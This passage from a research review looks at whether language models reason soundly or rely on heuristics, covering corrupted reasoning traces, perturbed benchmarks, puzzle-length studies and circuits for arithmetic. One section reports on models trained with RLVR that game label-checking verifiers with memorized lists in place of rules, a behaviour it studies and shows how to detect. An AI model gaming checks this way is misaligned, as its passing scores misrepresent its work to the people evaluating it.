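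The figure also depends on the model. Ye and colleagues reported a correct answer with a valid trace on 76.8 percent of problems with 23 operations, almost twice the rate in the later study. At most 23.2 percent of their model's correct answers could therefore have had invalid traces. If a third of the remaining problems had ended in a correct answer with an invalid trace, that share would have been about 9 percent. Puduppully and colleagues followed the original recipe but couldn't match its results on long problems, and doubling the amount of training made little difference. The trend with length in their results is more informative than the figure at any one length.

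### Training on traces that make no sense

If valid steps lead the model to the answer, corrupting the steps in its training data should make it perform worse. Puduppully and colleagues trained more models on the same problems and correct answers, but corrupted the traces in one of two ways. The swapped version paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem. The shuffled version put the words, numbers and symbols in the opening sentences of each trace in random order and left the rest intact. For comparison, they trained one model on answers alone.

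The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A program that always answered 0 would score about 15.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
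| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

None of the models trained on corrupted traces produced a valid trace. When asked about the bones of a shark, the model trained on swapped traces wrote about canned peas and chicken wings, then gave the correct answer, 11.

Its overall score of 82 percent is high partly because nearly half of the problems in that column need four operations or fewer, and the model solved almost all of those. It solved about 30 percent of problems with 11 operations and 20 percent of those with 15. The model that wrote no trace did better at every length in the table. Most likely, both models could solve short problems internally, and the irrelevant text either made no difference or did harm.

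Because the researchers shuffled whole sentences in the traces, the mildest version scrambled about 21 percent of the text, but the model trained on it did as well as the one trained on valid traces. Its two-point lead at 23 operations is not meaningful, since two runs of the standard recipe differed by ten points. The model trained with 30 percent of the sentences shuffled still solved 75 percent of 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without traces.

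One of that model's traces suggests why. It opens with a block of gibberish, but the readable steps after it use two numbers from the block, 13 and 22, which are correct values of quantities in the problem. The model had apparently calculated them and recorded them in a form no reader could follow. In another trace, the model took the wrong number from the block and answered incorrectly. These traces fail the checker completely, but they look more like badly written calculations than guesses.

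### Mazes, where irrelevant traces helped

An earlier study of mazes, *Beyond Semantics*, found much stronger effects. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid, using traces from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly explores the listed cell with the smallest sum of the steps taken to reach it and an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The trace records every cell that A* adds to the list or finishes exploring. A program replays the model's trace and rejects it if, for example, it enters a wall or explores a cell that isn't on the list. The final path counts as correct if it gets from start to goal by legal moves, even if it isn't the shortest.

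As in iGSM, correct answers were less likely to have valid traces when the problems were longer. In an experiment with loop-free mazes, 88 percent of correct paths had a valid trace when the search was as long as those in training, compared with 52 percent for the longest searches.

Swapping the traces had a very different effect from the one in iGSM. The table shows the percentage of correct paths.

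| Training mazes | Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | Loop-free | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Loop-free | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Random walls | Loop-free | – | 40.8 | 45.8 |

Every trace the swapped models wrote was invalid, yet they did about as well as the other models or better, including on types of maze they had never seen. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace's usefulness does not come from its meaning.

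Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ because the unfamiliar mazes had a new layout in a grid of the same size, whereas the harder word problems needed more operations in sequence. Their results support this. The swapped iGSM model fell from 100 percent at four operations to 20 percent at 15, and it had trained on all of those lengths, so unfamiliarity can't have been the cause. The longer problems apparently needed more steps than the model could do internally.

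The form of the answer may also matter. A path lists every move, so a model can do some of the work while writing it, and anyone can confirm that it is correct by following it, however bad the trace before it. The answer to an iGSM problem is a single number from 0 to 22, so if the trace is invalid, the reader has no derivation showing that the number is correct.

Neither difference explains why irrelevant traces were so much better than none in mazes but slightly worse than none in iGSM. Extra text can give a model room for more computation even if the text is meaningless. Searching a maze may benefit from that more than a long chain of sums does, but this is a conjecture. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the training traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100 percent, which suggests that using one kind of trace consistently matters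 more than using correct traces.

They also trained the maze models further with DeepSeek's method, GRPO, which tests the theory of outcome rewards. The model trained on loop-free mazes with correct traces improved from 80 to 90 percent accuracy on such mazes, and about 98 percent of its correct paths had valid traces. The model trained on random walls improved from 56 to 89 percent on its own type of maze, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81 to 43 percent. New successes with invalid traces can't fully explain that fall, because correct paths with valid traces also fell from about 46 percent of all problems to 39 percent.

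The theorem of Wen and colleagues predicts more valid traces only if they succeed more often than invalid ones. The swapped models show that a path can be right even when the trace has nothing to do with the maze, so valid traces may have little or no advantage in mazes. Models can do better when the reward includes the steps. On word problems much like iGSM, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that adding a reward for checked steps raised accuracy on longer problems by 4 to 5 percent, where a solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

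### Questions about a passage

The iGSM and maze models learned everything from artificial data. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, started from two small pretrained models and trained them to answer questions about a text. One question asks where a man was working while he also worked for Haigazian University. The trace has two steps, and a program can check both. The first names the type of question (here, what happened during another event), and the second quotes the relevant fact. For some models, the researchers replaced both steps in the training data with wrong ones but kept the correct answer.

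The results for one of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, followed no consistent pattern:

| Set of questions | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (events that overlap in time) | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| MARCO (real search queries) | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| bAbI (short reasoning exercises) | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |

Bhambri and colleagues suspect that the models learn the layout of a trace and ignore its content. That is plausible, but the task is a weak test of whether valid steps matter, because incorrect steps can't do much damage if the model doesn't need steps. Many of the questions need only one or two facts from the passage, and on two of the three sets the model did well with no trace. On CoTemp, the smaller model did better with incorrect traces, but a larger one, Llama-3.1-8B, did better with correct traces, scoring 82.0 percent with them and 79.3 percent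 with incorrect ones.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-wrote this study, the maze study and the later iGSM study, argues that people should not read intermediate text as a model's thoughts. The experiments show that a model can learn to write nonsense and then answer correctly, but the researchers taught the models to do this with thousands of examples in which a bad trace came before a correct answer. The iGSM model trained only on valid traces is better evidence about errors that researchers didn't put in the training data. Still, Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to leading models, which are thousands of times larger and whose traces no program can check in this way. For those models, researchers have to change the problems and test whether the models still answer correctly.

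### Did the models plan their solutions?

Ye and colleagues took their model's shortest-possible solutions as evidence of planning. But its training traces were also the shortest possible, so it may have copied their style. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40 percent of its traces on 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9 percent under standard training. That model was less accurate than the standard one on 15-operation problems (86.5 percent versus 98.8) but more accurate on 23-operation problems (68.7 percent versus 58.0). Calculating everything may have helped on the longer problems by giving it practice with longer traces.

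Another problem with the standard test is that the answer is always the last quantity in the chain, the one on which nothing else depends. A model could therefore work toward the end of the chain without using the question. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity, chosen at random. On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent, and from 1.3 to 9.6 percent in a version with more irrelevant sentences. Most of the extra steps belonged to the chain for the original question.

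Puduppully and colleagues take this to mean that the short solutions reflect how the questions are posed. Their numbers seem to support a milder conclusion, that the model selected its steps according to the question, but less reliably than the standard test suggested. A model that always worked toward the end of the chain would have added unnecessary steps to most of its solutions, but over 90 percent of this model's solutions had none.

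Ye and colleagues also froze their model and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from its internal states. Before the model wrote its first step, the probe could identify which quantities the solution would need, with 95 to 99.9 percent accuracy on standard questions. When the model calculated an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually classified it as necessary, so the mistake was often detectable before the model had written anything.

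A probe can show that a model's internal states contain information, but not that the model uses it. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* with a 3-million-parameter model that plays a number game. The player combines six numbers to reach a target, and a program checks after each move whether the target is still reachable. By the end of an attempt, probes could distinguish success from failure very well. But when the researchers pushed the model's internal states in the direction that the probes associated with success, its play did not consistently improve.

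The same caution applies to invalid traces. A step that uses the wrong quantity might come from a heuristic, such as copying the last value the model calculated, or from an error in an otherwise sound procedure. The checker marks both as invalid, and only experiments on the model's internal computation could distinguish them.

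## Tests on altered, longer and unfamiliar problems

A sound method applied without mistakes will not give a wrong answer when researchers alter a problem, but a heuristic may. The change that makes the heuristic fail is a clue to what it relied on. For example, the composite number 341 passes the base-2 Fermat test for primes, which shows that the test relies on a property that some composites share with primes.

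A lower score can also have causes that have nothing to do with heuristics, and they differ with the kind of change:

| What changes | Heuristic it can expose | Other reasons for a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | Recalling the answer to a known problem | Harder arithmetic |
| The structure that makes the usual method work | Applying a method out of habit | The new problem is harder or ambiguous |
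| Length | A method that works only on short cases | Slips add up, or the model runs out of room |
| Labels, such as the names of objects | Relying on labels that should not matter | The new labels are harder to read |

### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of grade-school word problems, so models may have seen its test questions during training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of these questions into templates and filled in each one 50 times with different names and numbers. They also added irrelevant statements to some problems. An invented problem shows both changes:

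| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Rosa fills 4 boxes with 6 pears each, then eats 3 of the pears. How many are left? | 21 |
| New name and numbers | Omar fills 7 boxes with 5 pears each, then eats 4 of the pears. How many are left? | 31 |
| Irrelevant statement | Rosa fills 4 boxes with 6 pears each, then eats 3 of the pears. Five of the pears are smaller than the rest. How many are left? | 21 |

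A model that can derive the answer 21 to a problem should also be able to derive 31 when the numbers change, but a model that only remembers 21 can't. All but four of the 25 models tested did better on the original questions than on a typical altered set. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Harder arithmetic is an unlikely reason, because the new numbers stayed close to the original range. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models had trained on the test questions. However, all 25 models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, most models would score lower on the variants even without having trained on the originals.

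The team also stresses how much scores varied among the 50 altered sets. For the small model Gemma2-9B, the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. Chance can explain a difference of that size, because a model with an 80 percent chance of solving each problem would typically have scores that span about 18 points across 50 sets of 100 problems.

For GPT-4o, the drop from the originals to the altered sets was already negligible in 2024. The model could still be relying on heuristics, because the altered problems keep the same form, and a method that depends on that form will work on all of them.

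### An irrelevant statement

The third pear problem needs the same calculation as the first. A model that has learned to use every number in a question might subtract the five small pears and answer 16. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added statements that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, performance fell by up to 65 percent, and all the leading models of the time did worse. Showing the models several solved examples with similar distractions did not fix this weakness.

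Neither memorized questions nor arithmetic errors can easily explain a drop this large. The result suggests that the models relied on a habit of using every number, which works in ordinary schoolbooks because nearly every number matters. But a reader might also assume that the problem mentions the small pears for a reason and conclude that they shouldn't count. Part of the drop may therefore come from a different reading of the question rather than an invalid step.

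### Sentences whose meaning points the wrong way

A model can sometimes work out who did what in a sentence from general knowledge, without analyzing the grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested this with sentences nested inside other sentences. In "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over", the last noun goes with the first verb, the middle noun with the middle verb, and the first noun with the last verb: the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over.

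Someone who ignored the grammar could still guess much of this. They would guess wrong for "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", because general knowledge suggests that the mailman delivered the mail, but in the sentence the waiter did.

The researchers wrote 360 sentences with one to six levels of nesting. Half were plausible. In the other half, each noun was paired with verbs that normally go with another noun in the sentence, so a model that matched nouns with their usual verbs would make predictable mistakes. When three models answered without first writing a reasoning trace, they did about equally well on both kinds of sentence at one and two levels of nesting. At six levels, they scored over 9 points higher on the plausible sentences.

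The size and direction of the gap depended on the question. Averaged over all levels, the models correctly answered 78.8 percent of questions about what someone did when the sentences were plausible and 51.2 percent when they were implausible. On questions about the consequences of someone's involvement, they did better with implausible sentences, at 20.4 percent compared with 14.8. Madhusudan and colleagues think familiar associations led the models away from the events in the sentence.

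The table gives the scores of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at the deepest level of nesting, in percent.

| Questions | Plausible, no thinking | Implausible, no thinking | Plausible, thinking | Implausible, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (who did what) | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |
| Medium (counting the participants, following a link) | 55.7 | 57.4 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Hard (causes and consequences) | 18.0 | 15.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

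The easy questions give the best evidence that thinking can replace a heuristic. When the meaning no longer helped, Claude lost 38 points without thinking but fewer than 3 with it.

Thinking also raised Claude's score on hard questions about plausible sentences from 18.0 to 58.8 percent. This improvement is little evidence about the heuristic, because Claude did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences, both with and without thinking. The questions are also difficult for reasons other than nesting, since Claude scored only 44.5 percent without thinking even on plausible sentences with a single level. The expected answers may be part of the reason. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the correct consequence of the dog's involvement is "none".

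On medium questions, thinking created a 13-point gap in favor of plausible sentences. It generally helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's models more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. The heuristic can also appear explicitly in a reasoning trace. In one trace, Gemini chose "cycled around" as the bicycle's verb because it made sense, although the grammar required "orbited".

### Renaming the objects

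The tests described so far compare a model's answers to two different problems. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) instead test a single answer twice. In their tasks, the model reads descriptions of some trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and must write a short logical rule that explains the labels.

Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A model could answer with the rule "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", or it could just write "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound". A scoring program that only compares labels accepts both answers, although the second contains no rule and can't classify a new train.

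Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT) separates the two by changing only the names of the trains and cars. Train0 might become t1, but it still has a red car and is still eastbound. The scoring program then applies the model's original answer to the renamed task. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it doesn't include t1. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original task but fails on the renamed one.

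This removes most of the usual doubts about tests on altered problems. The model does not answer a second time, so it can't make a careless mistake, reach its length limit or have trouble with unfamiliar names.

Some shortcuts were plain lists of eastbound trains, while others looked more like rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars, which amounts to the same list.

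Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 of them in the hardest group. The results for seven models or settings were:

| Model | Hardest tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on the hardest tasks | Shortcuts on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
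| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

A program that checked only the labels would have scored GPT-5 nano at about 77 percent on the hardest tasks and GPT-5 at about 50 percent, reversing their true order. More than 90 percent of all shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts when it had more computation available.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models trained without RLVR, and they conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with it. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because two Olmo-3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts, and neither did GPT-5 mini at low effort. The researchers also had to presume which OpenAI models had received RLVR training. The Olmo-3.1 result is more suggestive, because that model had the same kind of training as Olmo-3 32B for longer and began to take shortcuts.

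In an experiment that gives more direct evidence, researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. One copy's reward came from a program that checked the labels on the original task, and the other's came from a program that used renamed objects. Under the first program, the rewards for the original and renamed versions rose together until about step 250. Then the reward for the renamed version leveled off while the other kept rising, and by the end they differed by about 3.5 points out of 10. Under the second program, the difference stayed near zero.

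The experiment had only one run of each kind, so the timing could be accidental. But the theory of outcome rewards predicts this result, because a complete list always earns full reward, while searching for a rule often fails on hard tasks. The experiment shows that RLVR can produce the shortcut when the scoring program accepts it, but not that RLVR does so in general.

IPT catches answers that depend on names, but it can't catch a pattern that fits a few examples by coincidence. For example, the intended rule might concern red cars, but every eastbound train in the examples might also happen to have a short car while no westbound train does. A rule about short cars would then pass both checks, because renaming the trains does not change the length of their cars.

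### Rules for visual puzzles

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Santa Fe Institute, focuses mainly on coincidental patterns. The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few grids of colored cells before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The researchers asked for the rule as well as the finished grid, and classified the rules by hand.

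Models usually receive such grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each color. The digits are arbitrary, but the models sometimes treated them as numbers. In one puzzle, the correct answer was the color in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 found the values that appeared least often, put them in numerical order and took the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the correct answer. In another, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size and then by color number, and removed the first two. This rule also fitted the examples but failed on the new grid.

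OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1 percent of the puzzles in text form, compared with 73 percent for people, who saw pictures. When the models could run Python code, about 27 percent of the correct grids from o3 and from Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about 19 percent for Claude and 7 percent for people, though the human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about another 19 percent of people's rules. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but the grid matched the stated rule in over 90 percent of the cases the researchers examined.

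No answer to these puzzles can be proved, because even the intended rule is a guess from a few examples. Intended rules differ from unintended ones in how well they carry over to new cases. If someone assigned different digits to the colors, "take the middle color" would still work, but "take the second smallest digit" might not.

Beger and colleagues tried such a change of labels in a preliminary test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as ! and & in two sets of similar puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Accuracy was substantially lower on both sets in each of two runs. They suggest that training on such puzzles had made the model's methods depend on the usual digits. But rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read. Changing which digit stands for which color would test their explanation better, because the text would look as familiar as before.

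Accuracy could also understate the models' abilities. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, o3 often found the intended rule but failed to apply it. Even with Python, it produced only 29.2 percent of the grids correctly, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent.

Another way to expose a coincidental rule is to test it on more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles of this type and used it to produce 1,600, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested only models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 percent of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent.

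The model would have solved all ten grids in about 63 percent of the puzzles if it had always solved either all of a puzzle's grids or none, and in about 1 percent if its successes had been unrelated to one another. The actual figure suggests that many of its rules were only partly correct, though a model with the right rule can also fail by miscopying one cell. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain most of the failures, because the researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand, and for 69 percent of them, at least one model solved each of the ten grids.

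Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the three examples for each puzzle. It solved all ten test grids in 2 percent of the puzzles, compared with 58 percent when trained on 24 examples per puzzle. This improvement supports their suggestion that the network trained on three examples had learned shortcuts or partial rules, because extra examples rule out coincidental patterns.

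The reasoning models averaged 54 percent on the original ConceptARC and 31 percent on the new puzzles. The originals have been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on them. The new puzzles may also be harder, for instance because some show a count as stripes across the grid instead of as a separate bar.

### Longer puzzles

Making a problem longer can expose a method that works only on small cases, but it also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, which makes failures hard to interpret. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) became the best-known example of this difficulty.

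The team tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 4,095 for twelve. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the lists.

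Accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four puzzles when the puzzles were large enough. Near that point, the models also began writing shorter traces, although they were usually well under their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain level of complexity.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blames the experiment's design. Its three main objections concern different causes of failure.

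**Output limits.** Solving 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens (the units of text a model writes) at about ten per move, more than the 64,000 available to most of the models. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the cases with more than 12 disks. But most models failed before reaching nine disks, which Lawsen acknowledges is well below the limit. The reply suggests that models chose to stop early, and cites a trace in which one did so "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move near the beginning, and with eight disks the first failure typically came at around move 40 of 255.

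In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The original study included such cases and gave models no credit for saying they were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases too, and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 crossings.

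Lawsen asked several of the models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, rather than a list of its moves, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The standard program is sound. It moves the top n − 1 of n disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top. But this program appears in many textbooks, so a model may be able to write it from memory alone.

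Shojaee and colleagues tested the same point by giving the models an algorithm for solving the puzzles. This made no meaningful difference on the Tower of Hanoi or on a second puzzle. If the models had failed because their method was unsound, a correct one should have helped, provided that they followed it. The failures look more like trouble carrying out a long procedure.

The errors don't look like random slips at a constant rate, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five-disk puzzles. If that means it solved 95 percent of them, its error rate was about 0.17 percent per move, and at that rate it should have solved about 66 percent of eight-disk puzzles. Instead, models began to fail at about that size. The error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew, perhaps because each move depended on a more complicated arrangement.

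Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out slips by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words. The model then failed at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that random word choice did not cause the failure, but a model without randomness can still slip, and will make the same mistake every time.

River Crossing is better evidence that the models depend on familiar problems, because neither output limits nor slips accumulated over many moves can explain a failure within 11 moves. Claude produced over 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the training data. Lawsen offers a different explanation, that puzzles vary in how much searching each move requires, and in the Tower of Hanoi a simple rule determines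 the next move.

All these results come from models that are now old. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in obsolete models. He said that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem and that it would be interesting to revisit the experiments, but he gave no test results. In the same article, Kambhampati, who co-wrote the maze and iGSM studies, argued that newer models have raised the limit, but unevenly, and that most of the time they have probably not learned the underlying algorithm.

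Rerunning the tests on newer models could help decide between these accounts. If a quirk caused the failures, newer models should list all 4,095 moves for the 12-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes about 41,000 tokens, and solve River Crossing with three to five pairs. If Kambhampati is right, they should do much better on the Tower of Hanoi than on short but unfamiliar puzzles.

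## Heuristics found inside models

Some researchers study a model's internal computation because a wrong answer to an altered problem does not show which method produced it. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each containing thousands of simple units called neurons. A neuron's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to the text so far.

To find which components produce an answer, researchers change activations and check how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, such as "226 − 68 =", but replace one component's activation with the value it had on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer 158 becomes much less likely, the component mattered. In ablation, they set the activation to zero or to its average over many prompts, which removes any information it carried about the current prompt. Unlike a probe,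 both methods test whether the model uses the information.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. Single neurons often have several unrelated roles, so the team built a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million units called features, many of which have a clear meaning. They used it to graph how features influence one another on a prompt, then tested such graphs by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

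For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths. The first estimates the size of the sum, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The second determines the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95. The model's explanation of its answer includes carrying the 1, but these paths need no carry because the estimate already covers the tens.

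The last-digit path involves no guessing, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a table with 100 entries covers every case. Combining this digit with an estimate can give the exact sum. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the sum is the only number within 5 of it that has the right last digit. Here the estimate is 92, and of the candidates 85, 95 and 105, only 95 is within 5 of it.

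Suppose the estimate is always within 2.5 percent of the true sum. Two two-digit numbers add up to at most 198, so the error is at most 4.95 and the method is sound for all of them. It isn't sound for three-digit numbers. For 236 + 359 = 595, the estimate could be as low as 580.1, and the method would then give 585, the nearest number ending in 5. The 2.5 percent figure is invented, and a graph of one sum can't show whether Haiku's estimate is accurate enough for every two-digit sum.

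The last-digit table generalizes beyond particular sums. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. They caution that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes.

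### A bag of heuristics

An earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), found many partial rules working together. It examined four models, including Llama3-8B, on arithmetic problems with two numbers of up to 300. Activation patching showed that a few components copy the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, where neurons in the later layers build up the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

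Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns:

| Type of rule | A case in which the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | A number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same |
| Several results | The result of a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

To classify a neuron, Nikankin and colleagues compared the problems that activated it most with the problems that fit a rule, and assigned the rule if the two lists overlapped by more than 60 percent. They assigned at least one rule to 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation in Llama3-8B. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

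Rules that each narrow the answer only a little can together determine it. For example, four rules could apply to 226 − 68: the result is between 150 and 180, it is even, it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5, and it leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The first three leave 158, 168 and 178, and the fourth leaves only 158. Instead of eliminating candidates, each neuron in the model slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, so the model can choose a wrong number if the right one's score is not raised enough. On problems that Llama3-8B got wrong, more heuristic neurons applied on average than on problems it got right, but together they raised the correct answer's score slightly less.

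The researchers confirmed that the neurons mattered by switching them off (ablation). Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and lowered it less on other problems. The remaining rules kept most answers correct. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each problem, brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined.

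Llama3-8B answered 97 percent of the additions and 84 percent of the multiplications correctly, so its method was fairly reliable but not sound. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the rule types themselves, and that models which process numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that the models used in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction. However, many of these neurons directly promote particular answers, so copying their activations partly copies the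 answer. The original failure may have occurred earlier, when the model was working out what to add.

### Heuristics or an algorithm?

Other researchers describe similar computations as an algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a "Clock" method. This is like adding 59 to 36 by turning two dials 59 positions each. A dial with ten positions goes from 6 to 5, and one with 100 positions goes from 36 to 95.

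The first dial gives the same information as Haiku's last-digit path, so the choice between "algorithm" and "bag of heuristics" is partly a choice of description. Whichever description is used, soundness depends on whether the dials are precise enough and cover a wide enough range. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes addition as the noisy rounding of a continuous carry quantity. On that account, precision is central because noise could push the quantity across a boundary and produce a wrong digit even when the rule is correct.

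A stricter test of whether a model uses an algorithm is to change one intermediate result and see whether everything that depends on it changes correctly. Haiku passed this test when completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It activated features for Texas and then for Austin, and when Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Their graph of the model's computation also contained a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step method.

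The equivalent test for addition has not shown that models use column addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for different digit positions and confirms by intervention that they affect the answer. But Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, points out that changing these circuits did not adjust the carries properly. In column addition, if a change makes the ones digits add up to 10 or more, the tens must increase too.

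There is also some evidence of general-purpose mechanisms. *All for One* (2025) finds one subgraph, or set of connected components, that handles sums of two and three numbers, and contrasts it with a collection of heuristics. Naganna and colleagues note that the subgraph fails on word problems and code.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes in which an unseen state influences each visible symbol. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer, but no known algorithm matched their behavior across all 75 settings. A small transformer trained on just one such process learned almost exactly the predictor prescribed by theory. Near-optimal predictions are therefore not enough to determine which method a model uses, and a large model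 may not use the clean algorithm found in a small one.

### What reasoning training changes

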